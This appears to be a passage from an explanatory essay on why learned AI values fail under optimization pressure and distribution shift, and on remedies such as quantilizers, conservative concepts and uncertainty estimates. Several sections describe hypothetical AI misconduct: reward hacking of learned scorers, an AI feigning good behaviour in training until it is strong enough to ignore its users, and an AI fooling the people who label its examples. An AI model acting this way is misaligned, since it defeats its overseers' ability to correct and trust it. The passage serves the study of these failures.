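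Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different argument for AI risk avoids them. The second reply applies to the faces argument, which is a good answer to someone who expects an AI to leave something out of its goal, but not to someone who expects an AI to find the places where its evaluation is wrong.

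### How close is close enough

Grace also argues that an AI's values need not match anyone's exactly. People's values differ, and the same person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection, so a range of values is acceptable. On this view, an AI is safe if its values are close enough to human values, and more data brings them closer. Grace adds that it is hard to describe a goal close enough to human values for training to produce it, yet bad enough to cause a disaster.

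This argument is correct if d limits the error on every possible outcome. Let V be the true value of an outcome and U the AI's estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than d. The AI picks the outcome x with the highest U, while the best outcome is really x*. Then

V(x) ≥ U(x) − d ≥ U(x*) − d ≥ V(x*) − 2d

The middle step holds because no outcome has a higher U than x, and the other two follow from the limit on the error. If d is 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, the AI loses at most 2 points, however hard it searches.

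But training and testing measure average error. If U is exactly right for 99 percent of outcomes and wrong by 100 points for the rest, its average error is also 1. A maximizer could then pick a worthless outcome that U rates at 100. More data reliably reduces the average error on familiar inputs, but the largest error may remain, as it did in the spheres experiment.

Elsewhere in the essay, Grace gives a better answer to optimization pressure by questioning whether advanced AI will maximize anything. Exact maximization requires an impossible amount of computation, so real systems can only approach it. A thermostat barely pursues a goal. A more goal-directed system might also operate the windows, and an extreme one might build a mining empire to pay for keeping the room at 68 degrees. Many useful systems could stay far from that extreme. For example, a robot made of a huge number of if-then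 rules could tidy a house without looking for strange new ways to make it tidy.

The essay also argues that if maximizing a slightly wrong goal causes harm, customers have a reason to prefer systems that maximize less. The argument holds if the harm appears early and falls on the customer. One commenter replied that a capable maximizer would meet its users' expectations until it was strong enough to ignore them, so customers would get no warning from small failures.

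*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) responds to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky compared AI training to evolution. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet they came to love ice cream, which did not exist in the ancestral environment. Pope answers that people love ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding, which trains them to want more. His lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

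Continued learning is a reasonable reply to an argument about distribution shift, since a system that keeps learning doesn't have to rely on a concept fixed before the world changed. It is a weaker reply to an argument about optimization pressure, because developers can withhold rewards only from actions they recognize as bad. When a learned reward model assigns the rewards, training can also lead the system to bad actions that the model scores highly.

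### Would an agent look for its own mistakes?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, questioned in 2022 whether an intelligent agent would search for inputs that its own values misjudge. Turner's example was caring about a brother, and the argument goes as follows:

1. According to Goodhart's Curse, a powerful optimizer will magnify any error in its representation of what someone else wants.
2. Turner cares about his brother, but surely has an imperfect representation of what the brother wants.
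3. If Turner became far more intelligent, the curse therefore predicts that he would bring about a future his brother deeply regretted.
4. Turner can imagine the choices involved and is confident that he would not do this.
5. Either his care is perfect after all, or he is wrong about what he would do, or the curse doesn't apply to agents like him.

Turner favors the last explanation. Caring about someone influences which plans a person thinks of and makes some plans unattractive. The person doesn't rate every conceivable plan and carry out the highest-rated one. Someone who wants a friend to be happy would not hire an actor to convincingly play a happy friend, because that plan does nothing for the friend.

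Turner accepts that the optimizer's curse is real. He proposes that agents avoid picking the highest of a huge number of estimates, since they can know in advance that this method is bad.

The objection does rule out one kind of failure, in which an agent chooses to be fooled later. An agent that evaluates plans with its present values has no reason to do so, because it can foresee that the fake friend will not be a happy friend. But the smile maximizer's recognizer gives molecular smiley faces a high score in advance, so they are not fakes by the maximizer's own standard.

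Strong planning can also exploit mistakes in a learned evaluation, even when an AI sincerely wants to help. Suppose the AI considers a million plans for helping someone, predicts the results of each, and chooses the one its learned evaluation scores highest. This is best-of-n with plans in place of pictures, and it favors plans whose scores are too high. The AI could add a second check for suspicious plans, but if it learned that check from examples too, some bad plans may pass both. A well-meaning person can make the same mistake by talking a friend into an impressive job that the friend turns out to hate.

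Turner and his critics therefore agree that choosing the top-scoring plan from an enormous number is dangerous. They disagree about whether capable agents will do this. One possible reply to Turner is that people optimize too mildly to suffer the worst effects. He finds this unsatisfying unless someone explains what counts as mild and why AI would be different. That is a fair demand, but his own evidence is also limited, because he has to predict by introspection how he would act with abilities that nobody has had.

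An experiment could vary how much an agent plans while keeping its learned values fixed. The agent would consider ten plans, then a thousand, then a million, and researchers would measure the true value of the results with a standard it never trained on. If the true value fell as planning increased, the critics would be right about that type of agent. If the true value kept rising or leveled off, and the agent passed over bad plans that its evaluation overrated, Turner would be right about it. The researchers would also need to check how the agent plans without their intervention, because forcing it to choose the highest-scoring plan would assume the answer.

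Existing results don't settle the question. The agent in CoinRun ran past the place where its critic's estimate was highest, which fits Turner's view that agents don't necessarily seek high scores from their own evaluators. But it was a simple agent that didn't compare long plans. The reward-model experiments show that training can exploit a learned scorer, but the search came from outside the chatbot, so they don't show that a trained system would run the same kind of search on its own values.

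### What a language model can say about values

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, bases the case on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year. The post distinguishes three things an AI could do: understand human values somewhere inside its network, give people a usable way to ask how good any outcome is, and care about good outcomes. Barnett accepts that MIRI never doubted that an advanced AI could understand human values, and does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

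The post argues that MIRI underestimated how soon the second achievement would come. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to moral questions and usually does what users mean. Developers could soon ask a similar model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as a value function, which would be about as accurate as an ordinary person's judgment.

MIRI's older examples had made this look difficult. In one, a person wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's accounts of the broom, replied that they illustrated how hard it is to write a formal goal that would get a cauldron filled without serious side effects, and were never about whether an AI could understand the request.

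Yudkowsky replied to Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting a goal into its preferences, and the complexity of human wishes made this harder because there was more to put in. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which could be part of the machine but would not bring it much closer to working.

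Bensinger explained in the same discussion why preferences might be harder to train than beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably make mistakes in other subjects too, so training tends to correct its reasoning. But an AI with bad values can be just as good at astrophysics as one with good values. It may even behave well in training for the wrong reason, as when an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi makes diamonds because its trainers want them and it needs their cooperation. Another participant objected that developers control the reward and can penalize bad behavior as directly as false statements. They can penalize bad behavior that shows up in training, but that doesn't help them distinguish two motives that lead to the same behavior during training.

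Barnett correctly replied that Yudkowsky had answered a claim the post explicitly rejected. The post was about whether people could obtain a usable value function, and Yudkowsky mainly explained why having one would not be enough.

### Testing the value function against each route

GPT-4 handled a wide range of questions that nobody had labeled for it. That is good evidence that language models can extend human concepts to many unfamiliar cases, at least when someone describes those cases in words. This evidence also counts against the expectation that such a model would confuse a happy person with a picture of one.

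The evidence is much weaker for optimization pressure. Barnett defines the original problem as specifying "a utility function that can be optimized safely", a far higher standard than answering well when people choose the questions. An optimizer would choose the outcomes itself, including ones the model misjudged.

In the discussion, Barnett acknowledges that "weird bugs" might appear if an AI optimized a human-level specification of values to the extreme. He still thinks it more likely than not that developers could use a model's judgments as the reward for a human-level AI and get a satisfactory result, if they also solve the problem of making the AI adopt the intended goal. The AI researcher David Krueger adds that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot. A robot has more ways to act, and so more opportunities to exploit any difference between its values and people's.

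Developers often build reward models from language models, so the reward models have much of the same knowledge about what people like. Larger reward models withstood more optimization before quality fell, so a better value function would probably help. But no experiment has shown that a model with good moral judgment would withstand a search by a superintelligence.

### Comparing the answer with the 2008 wording

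Yudkowsky's distinction between predictions and preferences fits the 2008 design better than it first appears to. Hibbard's recognizer would supply the AI's values, so teaching it a concept's boundaries would also determine the AI's preferences. "Magical Categories" is therefore about preferences, even though it discusses classification at length.

However, the 2008 essay gives a different reason for expecting failure. Yudkowsky wrote that people underestimate "the difficulty of inducing the concept from training data". He said novices think the problem is "coercing an AI to make it do what you want", and that the real problem was communication. In 2023, he argued that developers lack a reliable way to put any complicated goal into an AI's preferences, even if the AI can predict human judgments perfectly. GPT-4's understanding is evidence against the 2008 reason but has little relevance to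 the 2023 one.

Hibbard's recognizer would have to be good before the AI became superintelligent, because engineers would have fixed it in place by then. A superintelligence might later understand exactly what the engineers had meant and still have the old recognizer as its values. So pointing out that a superintelligence would eventually understand people doesn't defend the 2008 argument. One participant in the discussion made a similar point, and Bensinger had already acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. Having a good model of human judgment while AI is still fairly weak gives developers an option that the 2008 essay didn't anticipate.

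The essay's mocking comparison with a chess program that learns from won and lost games is also weaker now, because DeepMind's AlphaZero later did something close to this. It played games against itself, trained a network to predict the winner from each position, and used the network to guide its search for moves.

AlphaZero also had a way to correct its errors that a smile recognizer lacks. When its search steered toward positions that the network overrated, AlphaZero tended to lose those games, and the results became new training data. The rules of chess determine who won, so each label was correct and easy to obtain. No comparable rule determines whether a new kind of world is good for people, and an AI that has already rebuilt the galaxy can't learn from the result and try again.

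### The argument in 2025

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares again argue that training doesn't give AIs the goals developers train for, using examples from evolution. Human ancestors who liked sweet food got more energy, so natural selection favored a taste for sweetness. People later developed sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy.

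Distribution shift explains why the sense of taste gets sucralose wrong. Ancestral diets didn't contain it, so natural selection could not correct the response. Optimization pressure helps explain why sucralose is so common, since companies look for substances that people find sweet and manufacture the ones that work. The example also fits Yudkowsky's 2023 answer, because people who know that sucralose contains almost no energy still enjoy it.

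## Cases where both routes operate, and the remedies for each

Both routes can operate in AI systems, as they did with sucralose, and either can lead to the other. Optimization can push a system's inputs away from its training distribution, and a new setting can expose more errors that an optimizer can exploit.

### Optimization that changes the inputs

A reward model learns from one collection of responses, and the chatbot trained against it then writes different ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes reward hacking as a distribution shift, because optimization leads to responses that the preference data barely cover. This is accurate, but the errors do so much damage because optimization also selects among these unfamiliar responses. The reward model may overrate some and underrate others, and optimization reinforces the overrated ones.

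Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general mathematical account of models that change their own inputs. Let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on its predictions. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on those cases:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on cases from D(θ)

Ordinary training compares different weights on the same data. Here, every change in the weights also changes the data.

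D(θ) covers more than optimization pressure. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The prediction has changed the case, but nobody selected the case for its score. Applicants do exert optimization pressure when they change their shoes or rearrange their finances to get a better score.

The usual response to both is to keep retraining on the newest data. This process settles if it reaches the best available model for the cases that model produces, a condition called *performative stability*. In an example based on one in the paper, 70 percent of a group of borrowers would repay after a neutral prediction of 50 percent, and each further percentage point in the prediction adds 0.2 points to the repayment rate. If the bank predicts 70 percent, 74 percent repay. If it then predicts 74 percent, 74.8 percent repay. The predictions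 approach 75 percent, where prediction and outcome agree.

However, predicting 75 percent does not minimize the performative risk. Under squared error loss, the best prediction is 83.3 percent, although only 76.7 percent of the borrowers then repay. The average loss falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because the inflated prediction makes the borrowers' behavior more uniform and so easier to predict. Retraining only adapts to a shift that the model has caused, whereas minimizing performative risk puts optimization pressure on the people whose behavior the model predicts.

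Repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people react weakly enough to each new model. Under certain conditions on the loss, each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most ε × β/γ, where ε measures how far the data move when the weights change, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If that factor is one half, the distance at least halves each round. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

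Perdomo and colleagues simulated this using credit-scoring data on 18,357 people. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but not when it was large. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to a broad class of algorithms that learn continually.

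*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model's performative risk can be arbitrarily far above the minimum. In one example, retraining leads to the model with the highest risk.

### A recommender that changes its readers

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether stronger selection makes a system change its inputs more. The paper defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behavior. For example, a program that predicts car crashes causes a welcome shift of this kind if it warns drivers and they avoid crashing. If the program was trained in summer, it will also meet snowy roads in winter, but that shift is not auto-induced because it would happen whatever the program did.

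Their main experiment simulated a news service with several types of user. A small neural network chose the type of article to put at the top of the page and learned to predict which type the user would click. Seeing an article always increased that user type's interest in its topic. Users who liked the top article became more likely to return, and others gradually left. The network could become more accurate either by predicting its users better or by ending up with more predictable users.

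Ordinary training adjusted the network only to reduce its current errors. The researchers compared this with population-based training, which also selects among networks. They trained 20 networks in parallel and, after every 10 steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. This selection favors networks whose users have become predictable, whatever the reason.

Over 20 runs of each method, the added selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed their interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left. At equal accuracy, the added selection caused more shift than ordinary training among networks that were more than 60 percent accurate, and less shift below that level.

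In the simulation, stronger selection increased the shift even though the measure of success stayed the same. Krueger and colleagues point out that the simulation guarantees some shift, so the finding is the increase. How much this matters for a real news service depends on how easily articles change real readers, which the researchers had to assume.

Another remedy, *context swapping*, keeps moving each network to a different copy of the simulated world. If a network makes its users more predictable, the next network to serve them gets the benefit. This largely worked in two simpler tests but failed in the news simulation.

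### When a new setting gives the search more to find

The routes can also combine in the opposite order. A system may gain new options when it becomes more capable or when its owner connects it to new tools. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats the behavior a system can reach and the amount of optimization as separate influences on its exposure to a proxy's errors.

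Suppose high-scoring false positives make up one in a million of the options in the old setting and one in 1,000 in the new one. The chance that best-of-n selects one is as follows:

| | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old setting | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| New setting | 1% | 63% |

Stronger selection alone adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, and the new setting alone adds one point. Together, they add 63 points. Developers who tested each change separately and added the results would expect a failure rate of about 1 percent.

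### An experiment that could separate the routes

The table also suggests a design for an experiment. Researchers would test one learned concept in a familiar and a new setting, with weak and strong selection in each. "Setting" has to mean the inputs available before selection, because strong selection makes the selected inputs unusual even in a familiar setting. Most of the main experiments fit into three of the four cells:

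| | Weak selection or none | Strong selection |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | Ordinary held-out tests | Gao and colleagues; Aouad and colleagues; Gilmer and colleagues (spheres) |
| New setting | Langosco and colleagues; Mishra and colleagues; Taori and colleagues (ImageNetV2) | Ban and colleagues (outside prompts) |

The emptiest cell is also the closest to the 2008 scenario, in which a powerful optimizer acts in a world its training never covered. The study by Ban and colleagues falls only partly in this cell because its unfamiliar prompts were also simpler than the familiar ones.

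Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, varied both factors more systematically. They had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. The questions came from GSM8K (school math), MATH-500 (harder math) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning problems). On all three, accuracy with 512 answers was lower than the best accuracy with any smaller number, by 7.7 percentage points on GSM8K, 3.0 on MATH-500 and 15.6 on BigBench-Hard.

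These figures don't establish how the two routes interact. The researchers call GSM8K the familiar setting because they used it to train a separate safeguard, but all three collections may have been equally new to the reward model. The collections also differ in difficulty. Accuracy on MATH-500 never exceeded 11.5 percent with the reward model alone, so it had little room to fall.

A cleaner test would train the reward model on some kinds of question and leave others out. For each kind, the reward model would choose from 4 answers and then from 512, and researchers could calculate what share of a perfect judge's gain on the same answers it achieves each time. Using shares would partly correct for differences in difficulty. If the share fell much more between 4 and 512 answers on the unfamiliar questions than on the familiar ones, the two routes would be making each other worse.

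### Quantilizers

Several existing remedies suit one route better than the other. More varied training data mainly helps with distribution shift, and a KL penalty limits optimization. Relabeling and adversarial training add correct labels for inputs that an optimizer has found. Three other proposals change how a system chooses or what it accepts.

The first is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed while a research fellow at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, weighted by the trusted probabilities.

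Discarding the rest makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm, however it is measured, rises by a factor of at most 1/q. If false positives make up one in a million of the trusted options and q is 1 percent, the chance of choosing one is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the false positives have the highest scores.

Best-of-100 provides the same protection, because it also makes no option more than 100 times as likely. A quantilizer does slightly better by the proxy. On average, its choice outranks 99.5 percent of the trusted options, compared with 99.0 percent for best-of-100. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on harm does better by the proxy than a quantilizer.

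The quantilizer's bound is useful only if disastrous actions are rare enough in the trusted distribution. If one trusted action in 100 is disastrous, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent could choose a disaster every time. A change of setting can make disastrous actions more common, because actions that were harmless where people learned them may be harmful elsewhere. The quantilizer therefore addresses optimization pressure but needs a separate protection against distribution shift.

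The protection also weakens when a system makes many decisions. With q at 1 percent, any single action becomes at most 100 times as likely, but a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely, and a particular series of five can become 10 billion times as likely. This matters if the harm comes from a combination of actions, such as a series of individually reasonable trades that crashes a market. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

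A quantilizer is also limited to actions that have some chance of occurring in the trusted distribution. Marklund and colleagues note that people want to reward AI for outcomes because it might achieve things nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer. A method that stays close to human behavior gives up much of that potential.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the guarantee and tested it. Let U be the proxy and I the part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out. If I is never positive and its average under human demonstrations is at least −k, then

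average true reward ≥ average U − k/q

where both averages are over the quantilizer's own choices. With k at 0.1 and q at 10 percent, the hidden loss is at most 1. But if the proxy can also underrate actions, the best guarantee may come from simply imitating people or from fully optimizing the proxy. If there is no limit on the error in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey compared the three approaches in three simple simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, called Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, while the true reward was for staying up and moving forward. An agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only when q was 1 percent. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a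 pinball game, which was the only task where the guarantee applied.

Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated an ideal quantilizer. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one participant called how to train a quantilizer "an open problem".

Developers can also limit selection by choosing how many responses to draw. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find the number at which true quality peaks. However, its experiments, like those of Aouad and colleagues, used a gold reward model as the standard of true quality.

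### Conservative concepts

Another approach makes the learned concept narrower. A *conservative concept* is a simple rule that fits the examples and accepts as little else as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 are labeled positive and 4, 14 and 28 negative. "All odd numbers" fits these labels, but so does "all prime numbers between 3 and 19", which accepts far fewer new cases. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it just lists the positive examples.

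A conservative concept of a smile might include only smiles on real people who are feeling pleasure. It would exclude molecular smiley faces even though nobody had thought to label them. The concept has to apply to the objects themselves, not to pictures of them. A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, so a rule about images wouldn't separate the two.

The article uses the burrito example to show how this approach could reduce the need for negative examples. If designers show an AI a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, it might make one containing ricin instead. If they show it both poisons, it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative concept could exclude all three because none of the positive examples contained any poison. A conservative planner would also buy ingredients and cook them instead of building a burrito with nanotechnology, or at least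 ask a person before doing something so unusual.

A conservative concept helps with both routes because it removes false positives before chance or a search can reach them, but it also rejects some genuine cases. If the designers did mean all odd numbers, the system wrongly rejects 21. A camera with a conservative smile detector would miss smiles in a country whose faces and customs its training data didn't cover. That is a minor fault in a camera, but it would matter in a medical system that must recognize a treatable disease in an unfamiliar population.

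One commenter asks whether this is just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. Such a penalty isn't enough in the number example. "All odd numbers" produces no false positives on the labeled cases, so even a hundredfold penalty adds nothing to its loss, and a preference for simplicity still favors it. The learner needs a separate reason to accept fewer unlabeled cases.

Christiano (2016) proposed that the AI consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the thing most likely to be one, instead of the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky replied that maximizing a probability can also lead to strange results. If the negative examples were stale burritos and the positive ones fresh, the AI might remove every trace of staleness and go even further in that direction. If it had learned to model the people labeling the examples, it might make a weird object whose appearance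 somehow convinces them that it is a burrito.

Christiano also questions whether the idea needs separate research. In another comment on Arbital, he describes a system whose designers have a working procedure for deciding what counts as a burrito. An agent that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could earn a high reward by making only those, so ordinary training should already produce cautious behavior. Without such a procedure, Christiano has no hope that the AI will extend the concept to new cases as intended. The argument works for burritos, which people can eventually test, but it is less useful for large changes to the world, because nobody has a reliable procedure for evaluating them.

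Even a narrow concept may include something terrible. Arbital notes that an AI restricted to familiar ways of producing smiles might still give people heroin. The article also warns that strong optimization would search for loopholes in whatever rule defines "conservative".

### Uncertainty estimates

A system can also estimate its uncertainty about an input and decline to act when that uncertainty is high. Under distribution shift, this works if the estimates are high for unfamiliar inputs. The smile camera could refuse to take a picture, or ask its owner for a label, when a face is unlike those in its training data. A classifier's confidence is a poor measure of this uncertainty, since a network can classify a meaningless pattern as a digit with 99.99 percent confidence.

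Yu and colleagues built a separate estimate, which they call *caution*. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers to GSM8K questions. Its predictions are accurate for answers like those and worse for unusual ones, so the size of its error serves as a measure of uncertainty. They then subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. They also tried ignoring the score and choosing the answer with the lowest uncertainty. Accuracy with 512 answers to choose from was as follows:

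| Questions | Score alone | Score minus uncertainty | Lowest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The estimate helped on all three collections, although the second network had trained on only one of them and needed no correct answers. The result is less impressive as a defense of learned scores, however, because choosing the most typical answer (last column) worked nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two. This reward model therefore contributed little or did harm. The method may be less useful with a good reward model, because such a model's best choices are sometimes unusual.

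Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such ensembles substantially reduce overoptimization in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. This suggests that some of the exploited errors are specific to one model. Ensembles do not protect against errors that all the models share, and alterations that cause one image classifier to mislabel an image often cause others to mislabel it too.

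Under optimization pressure, the uncertainty estimate becomes part of the target. An optimizer that maximizes the score minus the uncertainty will find inputs that the first network scores too high and the second wrongly marks as familiar. Suppose one option in a million is a false positive and the estimate catches 99 percent of them, leaving one in 100 million. If these still outscore the genuine cases, the best of a million draws is a false positive only 1 percent of the time, but the best of 100 million is one 63 percent of the time. The search needs a hundred times as many draws to find a false positive, but the safeguard doesn't stop it from eventually finding one. Yu and colleagues never drew more than 512 answers, so their experiment doesn't show how well caution would work against a much stronger search.

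The same problem affects systems that ask people for help. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep improving its objective by asking its designer about outcomes it is uncertain about. This would catch many mistakes in a new setting. But a strong search favors plans that score well with low estimated uncertainty, so the agent would have no reason to ask about them.
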